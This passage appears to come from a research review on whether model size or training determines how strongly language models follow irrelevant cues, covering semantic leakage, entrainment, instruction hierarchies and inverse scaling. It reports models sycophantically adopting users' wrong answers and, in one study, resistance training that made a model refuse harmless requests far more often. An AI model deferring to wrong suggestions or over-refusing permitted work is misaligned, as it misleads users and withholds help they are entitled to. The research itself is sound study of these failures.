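Changing the question itself tests more directly whether abstraction helps with unfamiliar wordings. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made small changes to grade-school math problems, using about 100 problems for each kind of change, and gave both versions to Meta's Llama 3.1 at three sizes. Their score is the percentage of problems on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so it counts improvements as instability too.

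| Change to the problem | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Different word or idiom for a concept | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Added word or phrase expressing an attitude | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of 13 kinds of change | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that scale helps mainly with surface changes. That seems too narrow, since the smaller models also struggled with new words for the same concept and with casual style, and larger models handled both better. Abstraction should help most with these two kinds of change. However, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for spelling runs from 5.5% to 17.4% in the smallest model and from 0.6% to 7.0% in the largest, so small differences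 between the two larger models mean little.

Negation is a different kind of test because it changes meaning. Suppose Sara has 10 apples and gives away 4, and the model must work out how many she has left. If the problem is changed so that she did not give away the 4 apples, the answer changes from 6 to 10. The researchers updated the correct answers in such cases, so they counted a model as unstable if it kept its original answer. Such a model responded too little to a word that mattered. Some other negations do not affect the answer, and a stable model should keep its answer in those cases. The negation score therefore reflects both comprehension and resistance to irrelevant cues, so its flat trend between 70 and 405 billion parameters is weak evidence about resistance.

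The added expressions of attitude are closer to such cues, because they suggest a feeling that is irrelevant to the arithmetic. Their effect fell from 7% to 1%, which fits the view that better models discount them, though the intervals overlap.

Training may matter more than size for negation. The reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 scored 7% and 9% on it, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But when Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 that a text had been changed and how, its stability did not consistently improve.

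### What this view predicts

If better understanding helps models ignore cues, larger models should be less susceptible than small ones, most clearly to cues that small models already recognize. Larger models can't get much better at recognizing those cues, so their better judgment should make the cues shift their responses less.

The improvement should also be selective. The same sentence about yellow should influence answers about someone's job less, but still influence answers about what color to paint his room. If both effects shrink, the model has become less responsive to context in general. Meaningless text should be considered separately, because *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) found that larger models resisted meaningful distractions better but copied meaningless ones more.

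Training a model to ignore irrelevant remarks in one language or on one topic should help it ignore them in others, and this effect should spread further in models with more abstract representations. Combining cues would also test this view against the opposing one, which predicts that each added cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount. A model that judges relevance well should instead respond very little to one cue and disproportionately to several that seem deliberate.

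The strongest evidence against this view would be a more capable model that more reliably rates irrelevant cues as irrelevant when asked, but still changes its answers in response to them as much as a less capable model does.

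## The case that training matters more than capability

Developers can use training to shape how a model responds to cues. For example, they can reward it for using every detail a user mentions, or for keeping its answer when a user disagrees. On this view, capability determines whether a model can detect a cue, and training determines how much the cue influences its response.

Suppose that in the Bayesian multiplier, rL + (1 − r), capability sets the cue's strength L, and training sets r, the probability that the model treats the cue as relevant. A cue with L = 9 would multiply the odds by 1.08 in a model with r = 0.01, but by 5 in an equally capable model with r = 0.5. In a weaker model with L = 3, the multipliers for the same two values of r would be 1.02 and 2. A chart of susceptibility against size would then mostly reflect how each developer had trained its models, so we would have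 no reason to expect a single trend.

### How post-training can push both ways

Someone who asks for gift ideas and mentions that his father likes yellow probably wants the answer to reflect that. A model rewarded for helpful answers therefore learns to try to use each detail, including irrelevant ones.

Even training that contains no cues can make a model follow them. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples. When a user then hinted at a wrong answer in chat format, the model switched to it about as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Base models can barely answer questions in chat format, so part of this change may be learning to answer. In another test that avoids this problem, the researchers gave the base model eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question, either with chat roles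 or as plain questions and answers. Among questions it answered correctly in both formats without a hint, adding a hint changed its answer 46% of the time with chat roles and never without them.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better responses, can further increase the influence of cues. The final training stage in two model families rewarded answers that a program could check, so it gave no direct reward for agreeing with users. Cues still became more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons.

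Consistency training, by contrast, can make models harder to steer with cues. Developers record a model's answer to a plain question, then train the model to respond the same way when the question includes a cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested one version of this method on Gemma 2 2B, and the share of questions on which the model avoided a user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 64%. Another version helped four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash without lowering their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. But the method reinforces whatever the model already does. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made some deliberately flawed research models defer to users even more.

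Training can also make a model follow cues less without teaching it which ones to trust. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of consistency training on two small models. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. About 80% of the hints in training were wrong, so ignoring them all was a good strategy, but two variants that accounted for whether each hint was right didn't solve the problem. The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. In one comparison with Llama, training removed 82% of the tendency to follow wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for hints placed after them. Training did control how much influence a hint had, but mainly for hints in the position it had covered.

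Models might learn better judgment from a different reward. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment in which hints were right half the time and models earned a reward for correct answers either way. The resulting models still did well when the hint was right.

### Training on an order of priority

AI companies also train models to rank the sources of their instructions. OpenAI puts the system message first, which carries the company's own rules, then the developer who builds an application, then the user, then the output of tools such as web searches. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines this instruction hierarchy as a process of elimination that starts with every possible response and goes down the list, keeping only the responses that satisfy each source. If a source's instructions would leave no responses, the model ignores them. For example, if the system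 message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model ignores the user's request.

Models don't necessarily learn to put the system message above the user as they get better at following instructions. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that followed a single formatting instruction 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message and the user gave opposite instructions, the models obeyed only the system message in 10% to 46% of responses. GPT-4o did so in 40.8% of responses, compared with 45.8% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than its 8-billion-parameter one.

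Training can raise these rates considerably. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) wrote 7,192 examples, half of them with conflicting instructions, and rewarded models for following the system message. The table shows accuracy on a separate test of conflicting instructions. In both columns, the models received a reminder that the system message takes precedence.

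| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 23 points, while increasing model size from 4 to 14 billion parameters without training raised it by 13. Training changed MMLU scores by less than half a point, so it changed the models' priorities without making them more knowledgeable. Larger models still scored higher both with and without training, which suggests that capability helps too.

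The newest model needed hardly any of this training. It may have been more capable, or its developers may have already trained it on the same rule. Without the reminder, it scored only 71%, so it could often apply the rule but didn't always do so unprompted.

Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini in a similar way, and its average score for resisting lower-priority instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Its accuracy on hard science questions stayed at 83%, but the share of comparisons in which its chat answers beat those of an older model fell from 71% to 66%. When the researchers left out the training exercises that counted refusal as a failure, the resistance score was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for not refusing harmless requests was 83.1% instead of 95.0%. As with consistency training, a model rewarded only for resisting can learn to resist too much.

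These results are only indirect evidence about cues, because the hierarchy ranks instructions and "He likes yellow" isn't an instruction. A stray remark in a system message might be given more weight because of its position. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) built on earlier findings that models often disregard the priority of the system message but strongly obey social cues, such as appeals to authority or consensus. Zeng found stronger signs of conflict inside the network when the system message and user disagreed, but the models consistently resolved only the social conflicts. Detecting a conflict and giving priority to the right side are therefore separate abilities, as this view requires.

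### When a user disputes the evidence

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would keep to scientific evidence when a user disagreed. They asked 19 models whether experts' confidence in each of 770 claims from US government climate reports was very high, high, medium or low. The models saw the claim alone or with increasing amounts of supporting text. The fullest version included the experts' explanation of their confidence.

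A neutral prompt only asked for the rating. In the direct prompt, the user claimed to know the field and gave a wrong rating. The skeptical prompt questioned the correct rating, and the authority prompt said that several researchers favored the wrong one. The wrong rating was always at the far end of the scale. This table shows accuracy with the authority prompt and no supporting text:

| Family | Parameters | Accuracy |
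|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 54.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 36.0% |

The smallest Gemma model probably missed the pressure instead of resisting it. It looks the most robust because its accuracy was the same as under the neutral prompt, but a model that always answered "high" would score almost exactly the same, since the experts had high confidence in 53.9% of the claims. Susceptibility would also rise and then fall if models got better at recognizing pressure before their judgment improved, so the Gemma results don't favor training over capability as the explanation.

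Comparing models of similar size better supports the claim that training matters more than capability. Under the authority prompt, accuracy was 4.3% for Mistral-7B, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model was more sensitive to the skeptical prompt, which cut its accuracy from 31.8% to 14.7%. Size can't explain these differences between model families, but the models also differ in pre-training and general ability.

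Supporting text didn't always help either. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy under pressure fell from 26.9% with the claim alone to 11.7% when the text described the evidence and its gaps, then rose to 47.3% when the text included the experts' explanation. Even with that explanation, accuracy didn't rise steadily with model size in either the Gemma or the Qwen family.

Koneru and colleagues conclude that susceptibility depends on post-training and how models represent information, not on parameter count alone. Their experiment didn't vary the training of any one model, so this is a plausible interpretation rather than a direct finding. All three pressure prompts also ended with the instruction "Please rate it accordingly," so some of the models may have been obeying the user rather than responding to a cue.

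### Does pre-training decide instead?

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by training two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, then measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing responses to matched prompts. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the models how much of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%.

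Models with the same base model had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data. If post-training determined their biases, we would expect the opposite. A standard measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

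This is good evidence that models already have tendencies before post-training, but 0.104 is still a weak grouping. The comparison also concerns the pattern of biases across tests, and post-training can greatly change their size. Both base models scored near zero on one test of whether a model mistakes a believable conclusion for a valid argument, but after their original instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most models kept the direction associated with their base. Post-training seems to have brought out tendencies from pre-training.

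The experiment also used general instruction data that wasn't designed to reduce these biases. It is therefore evidence against the claim that any post-training will determine a model's susceptibility, but not against the claim that targeted training can. The two base models differ in both design and pre-training data, so the experiment can't establish which mattered.

Evidence from inside models suggests that post-training mostly changes how strongly models use a mechanism they already have. Gupta and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry hints to the answer already exist after pre-training. In two models, they then replaced the attention patterns in six middle layers with those from the model's preceding version, and also did the reverse. These swaps moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

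The claim that training matters more than capability is more useful if it means that training can make equally capable models respond very differently to the same cue. Counting pre-training as training would make the claim easier to defend, but it would then rule out very little, because pre-training also produces most of a model's capability.

### Do safety scores rise with capability?

If training determines how a model behaves, tests of behavior should track general capability less closely than tests of knowledge do. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this for a range of safety tests in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined scores on 12 general tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more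 capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, text settles the answer | Reading despite stereotypes | 76.8% |
| BBQ, text leaves the answer open | Not relying on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
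| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

More capable models did better on the version of BBQ where the text supplies the answer, but not on the version where only a stereotype points to one. They improved at recognizing relevant evidence without improving as much at ignoring a cue.

The sycophancy result supports this view less well, because sycophancy correlates fairly clearly with capability (−66.8%). The correlation was almost the same in base models (−65.6%), so post-training can't be the whole explanation. But all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later training against sycophancy could have changed the trend.

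Research on newer models has found weaker links between capability and behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' popularity in a public chat ranking and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with models' balanced accuracy in judging whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records they correctly called harmless.

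In the same research, two Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored similarly on hard science questions. On a test of refraining from harmful tasks, however, version 3.1 scored 0.78 and version 3.3 scored 0.39. This gap is what one would expect if training matters more than size, but a model also gets credit on the test if it tries a harmful task and fails, so part of the gap could reflect skill.

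Comparisons of a few models can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues initially found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, but only 0.02 across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many studies of size and susceptibility cover seven models or fewer.

### What would support or refute this view

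If training matters more than capability, models that share a base but have different post-training should differ more in susceptibility than models of different sizes with the same post-training. Meta's assistant and Tulu-3 share a base but differ in susceptibility, which fits this prediction. A full test would apply several training methods to every model size in one family and compare the differences between methods with the differences between sizes.

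If training matters more than capability, the effect of model size on susceptibility to cues should vary by developer and by cue. If a developer trains its larger models to resist a user's wrong suggestions, susceptibility to those suggestions should fall with size, while the effect of mentioning an irrelevant favorite color might not change. Training that targets a particular cue should also change that cue's effect without changing general test scores much.

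The view that training matters more than capability would be wrong about a cue if susceptibility to it consistently rose, or consistently fell, with capability across many model families, despite large differences in their training. The view would also be weaker if targeted training changed a model's response only to cues with the exact wording and position used in that training, because developers could then control its response to a few familiar cues but not to the many others it will encounter.

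## Do irrelevant words and ideas affect larger models more?

Gonen and colleagues call the school bus driver answer an example of semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant concept in the prompt shifts the generated text toward related concepts. Leakage should increase with model size if better understanding makes cues more influential, and decrease if it helps models ignore irrelevant ones.

### How the leak rate works

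The leak rate compares what a model writes with and without the concept. A separate program rates how close each continuation is in meaning to the concept. A prompt scores 100 if the continuation written with the cue is closer, 0 if the control continuation is closer, and 50 if they tie. The leak rate is the average over all prompts. Here are four invented examples:

| Prompt with the cue | Continuation without the cue | Continuation with the cue | Score |
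|---|---|---|---|
| "He likes yellow. He works as a" | teacher | taxi driver | 100 |
| "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" | pizza | pizza | 50 |
| "He likes green. He works as a" | gardener | accountant | 0 |
| "She likes the sea. Her favorite dish is" | lasagna | grilled squid | 100 |

The leak rate is (100 + 50 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 62.5. Chance is 50, because a cue with no effect would move continuations toward the concept about as often as away from it.

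The leak rate measures how often answers move toward the concept, not how far, so a slight drift counts as much as an absurd answer. A model that writes the same thing whatever the cue scores 50 and appears perfectly robust. With 109 prompts and one continuation each, a leak rate near 75 has a margin of error of about 8 points.

### Leakage in small and large models

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 such prompts and tested 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They sampled continuations at several levels of randomness and rated them with three similarity programs. Every model scored above 50 with every program, and the scores ranged from 61.2 to 85.5. The table shows the Llama results with one program, BERTScore.

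| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 71.6 | 76.3 |

The base versions leaked slightly more as they got larger, but this trend was not consistent with the other two programs. Across all three, the 70-billion-parameter model leaked more than the smallest model of the same family and type in only 7 of 12 comparisons. The assistant version leaked more than its base version in all 15 comparisons. Gonen and colleagues suggest this is because post-training rewards specific, informative text, and a continuation built around the cue seems more informative than a generic one. OpenAI's models also showed no steady trend, since GPT-4 leaked less than both the older GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

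Two people who didn't know the purpose of the experiment also judged which continuation was closer to the concept. Their judgments gave the largest Llama 3 assistant a leak rate of 66.7, compared with 71.2 to 77.3 from the programs. So the effect is real, but the programs' figures may be somewhat too high.

Smilga tested smaller models because she thought they might not have learned the associations that leak. She gave four Qwen2.5 assistants the same 109 prompts and a larger new set about colors, and rated the continuations with BERTScore and SentenceBERT.

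| Parameters | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Color prompts, BERTScore | Color prompts, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 billion | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest model had the lowest score in three of the four columns, but it also wrote "tree in the yard" whatever the color of the house. The 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 7-billion one in three columns, mostly because it repeated words from the prompt. When a cake had tangerine orange icing, for example, the model made the candles tangerine orange too. That counts as leakage, but repeating a color takes much less abstraction than connecting yellow with buses.

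Repetition matters less when the prompt mentions a color and the answer should be something else, such as a job. On those prompts, the leak rates of the four models, from the smallest model to the largest, were 65, 73, 70 and 88 by BERTScore and 71, 73, 74 and 70 by SentenceBERT. The largest model therefore had by far the highest leak rate under BERTScore and the lowest under SentenceBERT, although both scored the same continuations. On 60 prompts with names and idioms, such as "seeing the world through rose-colored glasses", the smallest model leaked more than the largest by both measures.

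These results are poor evidence that leakage keeps rising once a model knows the associations. Smilga also used a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model to fit it on her hardware, and the compression may have changed its behavior.

### When the concept is only part of the scene

Chen and colleagues, who found that Henry's koalas affected Michael's food, also measured how much a person's connection to the concept matters. In their gender test, someone walks past a place such as a flower shop or, in a direct version, shops there. The two versions covered 124 concepts with a gender stereotype.

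In the models' written answers, the indirect version shifted gender toward the stereotype 73% as much as the direct version did. The researchers also compared the probabilities of words such as "she" and "he" in the four base models. The direct version multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 and the indirect version by about 1.9, which makes the indirect effect 81% as large on the researchers' logarithmic scale.

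Shopping at a cosmetics store is some evidence of a person's gender, but walking past one is almost none. A model that judges relevance well should therefore respond much less to the indirect version, walking past, than to shopping. The ratio of the indirect response to the direct one is a better test of judgment than the leak rate, because a model can't lower the ratio just by responding less to everything.

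Eight of the nine models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to reveal a trend with size. The ratio differed more between two models of about the same size, Qwen 2.5 7B (63%) and Mistral 7B (92%), than between Llama models with 3 billion parameters (88%) and 8 billion (78%). The lower ratio in the larger Llama model might mean that it detects relevance better.

### Copying words from the prompt

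Some apparent leakage may come from a simpler tendency to repeat words from the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models raise the probability of any token that has already appeared in the input, even a random one, an effect they named contextual entrainment. For example, putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and including them in the prompt can raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning influences how strong the effect is.

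*Better and Worse with Scale* tested how entrainment changes with size in seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As in the Berlin example, the researchers put a false claim, a related fact, an irrelevant statement or a random word before each question. They measured entrainment by how much this added text raised the score of a word it contained, such as "Munich" in a false claim or the random word "Telescope".

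They fitted the results to a power law, E(N) = aN^b, where E is the effect, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. The effect grows with size if b is positive and shrinks if b is negative. For random words, b was 0.217, so doubling a model's size multiplies the effect by 2^0.217, or about 1.16. The largest model is 117 times the size of the smallest, so by this formula its effect should be 117^0.217, or about 2.8, times as large. The measured effect rose from 0.82 to 1.97, a factor of 2.4.

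The table also gives the right answer's average lead, which is its score minus the score of the word from the added text. A negative lead means the word from the text scored higher.

| Added text | Effect, 111 million | Effect, 13 billion | b | Lead with the text, 111 million | Lead with the text, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 | −5.53 | 1.03 |
| Related fact | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
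| Irrelevant statement | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 | 5.54 | 8.24 |

The effect of false claims fell by about three quarters, while the effect of random words more than doubled. The researchers found the same four directions in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant words.

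The second half of that conclusion needs a qualification, because the larger model was more sensitive to the random word but less likely to give it as the answer. The word raised its own score more in the larger model, but the right answer's lead was also larger, at 8.24 compared with 5.54 in the smallest model. Those leads correspond to odds of roughly 3,800 to 1 and 250 to 1 against answering with the random word.

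The curves also don't justify predictions about much larger models. In Cerebras-GPT, most of the change happened below 2.7 billion parameters. From there to 13 billion, the effect of false claims fell only from 2.46 to 2.30, and the effect of irrelevant statements from 4.67 to 4.61. The Pythia trends were steadier, but they end at 12 billion parameters.

### Words or ideas?

The growing effect in this experiment comes from words rather than ideas. The researchers measured whether "Telescope" made "Telescope" more likely, but not whether it made "astronomer" more likely. Copying a word requires no abstraction, so the increase is weak evidence that abstraction makes models easier to steer. If it does, the effect should grow most for cues that small models don't understand, but here it grew most for a single random word. Irrelevant statements do express ideas, but the researchers tested those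 only for word repetition too.

Copying and association may still depend on some of the same attention heads. In Kukreja and colleagues' five models, the heads that respond to an irrelevant sentence promoted both the words in that sentence and words associated with it. A sentence about computers would therefore also promote other computing terms to some extent. All five models are small, so the finding can't show whether association grows faster than copying as models get larger.

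Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, come closer to separating the two. They tested 20 models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model an opinion on one topic, such as what sort of neighbors the speaker wants, then asked about another, such as the importance of family, and measured how much the opinion raised the probability of various full-sentence responses.

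Seeing the opinion in the context made models more likely to repeat it, but this effect was smaller in larger models. In Qwen3, it multiplied the probability of each of the opinion's tokens by about 50 in the smallest model and 28 in the largest. The opinion also made the opposite opinion on the same irrelevant topic more likely, and this effect grew with model size in every family. It multiplied the probability of each token by roughly 1.5 to 1.8 in the smallest models and 2.2 to 2.7 in the largest. Liu and Chu interpret this to mean that larger models extract more of the topic or style from the context.

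This is the best evidence so far that ideas influence larger models more, but style could well explain the result instead. GPT-5.4 wrote both the supporting and the opposing statements, so they probably share phrasing and many words. The researchers also measured the probability of sentences they had chosen themselves, and a sentence can become much more likely even though the model would still almost never write it.

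### Does it help to have a right answer?

Larger models seem to resist irrelevant words and ideas better when a question has a known answer, such as the capital of Germany, but the advantage is less consistent when many answers would do, such as a stranger's job. One possible explanation is that scale helps when a model has learned a fact that competes with the irrelevant content. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested it directly.

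A cue could have little effect when one answer is far ahead and a large effect when two are close. Suppose it raises a wrong answer's score by 2. If the right answer leads by 8, its lead falls to 6, and the odds in its favor fall from about 3,000 to 1 to about 400 to 1, so the model will still almost always answer correctly. But if two jobs are both plausible and one leads by only 1, adding 2 to the other's score puts it ahead and raises its share of their combined probability from 27% to 73%.

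Larger models tend to predict factual answers more confidently. Before any text was added, the right answer's lead over the random word rose from 6.27 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 10.42 in the largest. This lead grew more than the random word's effect did. More knowledge about the world wouldn't create a similar lead for one job over another, because the prompt doesn't specify the job.

*DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise conclusions as new information arrives, fits this explanation. In its easy cases, irrelevant updates wrongly changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer 36.2% of the time, the 70-billion-parameter version's 15.2%, and GPT-5.1's 0.9%. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as the larger Llama but changed its answer only 0.2% of the time. Confidence was less stable than the answers. Irrelevant updates moved GPT-5.1's confidence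 about three quarters as far as relevant ones did.

The evidence on whether post-training reduces these effects is mixed. When Liu and Chu put a true statement about a different item before factual questions, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but only from 79.2% to 73.0% in the assistant version. In Gonen and colleagues' open-ended prompts, irrelevant ideas leaked into assistants' responses more than into base models'. This difference may not be due to factual questions having right answers, since exam questions have them too. When Zhang and colleagues put made-up words before exam questions, two newer assistants were less stable than their base versions. In Gemma 4 12B, the accuracy loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points after post-training.

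*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger counterexample. Each of its 3,500 prompts presents a false rule, for instance about physics or history, and several examples that follow it. The prompt also includes a hint that the rule is only someone's personal theory or an unsupported revision, and ends with a question whose real answer differs from the rule's answer. Among responses that matched either answer, the share matching the real one fell from 27.6% in the Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% in the one with 14 billion, while scores on a general test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%.

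These models probably knew many of the facts, yet size didn't help them. But a series of worked examples, like consistently flipped labels, suggests that the user wants the pattern continued. When the researchers removed the examples, the reality rate rose by about 30 points on average. Knowing a fact may therefore protect a model only if the prompt makes clear that the user wants the fact.

A direct test would put the same cue, such as "Henry likes koalas", before two versions of a question. In both, the model might complete "Michael's favorite food is", but in the second it would also have read that Michael's favorite food is lasagna. If the explanation is right, the cue's effect on the answer should shrink much more in the second version as models get larger. Measuring the scores as well as the answers would show whether the cue itself gets weaker or is only outweighed by stronger competing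 information.

### Evidence from newer models

Cerebras-GPT and Pythia date from 2023, and even their largest versions are small by current standards. The leak-rate experiments cover somewhat newer models, but the most recent is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. These results provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The available tests of those models use other kinds of irrelevant text.

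Zhang and colleagues, who added made-up words to questions, provide the clearest comparison between leading models. Without the added words, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on MMLU-Pro (78.0%, 81.2% and 80.2%). On the worst-affected tenth of questions, the added words lowered their scores by 19.7, 26.2 and 10.0 points. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models tested without reasoning, but GPT-5.4 lost more points than the older GPT-4.1, so newer models didn't steadily improve.

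The made-up words also affected different questions in each model. The correlation between two models' changes averaged zero, even when their overall scores were similar. If shared associations caused the changes, the models should agree more, since most were trained on text about yellow school buses. The effect of made-up words therefore seems to be different from leakage, and reducing one won't necessarily reduce the other.

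Li and colleagues also tested their false rules on six leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest reality rate, at 55.1%, but still followed the false rule in 40% of its responses. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest reality rate, at 13.6%, and the other four were between 37% and 45%. Developers' training choices may explain the spread, but this comparison can't separate the effects of those choices from the effects of capability.

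There is less evidence on questions without a right answer. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added a string of random characters to moral dilemmas. The string produced a statistically significant shift in GPT-5.2's choices in one of six comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of any effect.

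Assistants that remember their users provide a closer parallel to "He likes yellow". A user who once mentioned liking strongly rhythmic music may later ask for something to help them sleep. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide whether to ignore a remembered preference, use it as one consideration or let it determine the answer. The table shows how often they ignored irrelevant preferences when the prompt contained one preference and when it contained three to eight.

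| | One preference | Several preferences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 26% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The three larger models fit that pattern, but Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the four, did worse than the others when given a single preference. Two of the models are from OpenAI and the other two are each from a different developer, so the comparison also mixes differences in capability with differences in training. But GPT-5 was far worse than people at judging whether each preference applied, even though the prompt explicitly asked it to do so.

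The format of memories in a prompt also matters. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that received facts about a user either as one long list or sorted by area of life. The best sorted format reduced leakage from one area into another by an average of 8.8%, with no change to the models or the facts. Comparisons of model sizes therefore have to keep the format the same, or a difference in layout could be mistaken for a difference in judgment.

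## When larger models or longer reasoning do worse

A random word gained influence as the Cerebras-GPT models grew, but the right answer's lead grew even more. On some other tasks, larger models give more wrong answers than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. Accuracy can also fall when the same model reasons for longer. Both patterns would support the view that better understanding gives cues more power, but only if a misleading cue causes the decline.

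### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples and showed that performance fell with size in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organizers then ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because an entrant could make larger models appear to do worse by marking right answers as wrong. These people agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

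The contest drew 99 entries. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the standard for a first or second prize, partly because the entries didn't demonstrate serious real-world consequences. Entrants looked for tasks that large models fail, so the winning tasks are evidence that inverse scaling exists but not that it is common.

In one winning task, Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

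Larger models know the proverb better, but they are also better at following instructions, so the result depends on which pull is stronger. Here is an illustration with invented scores:

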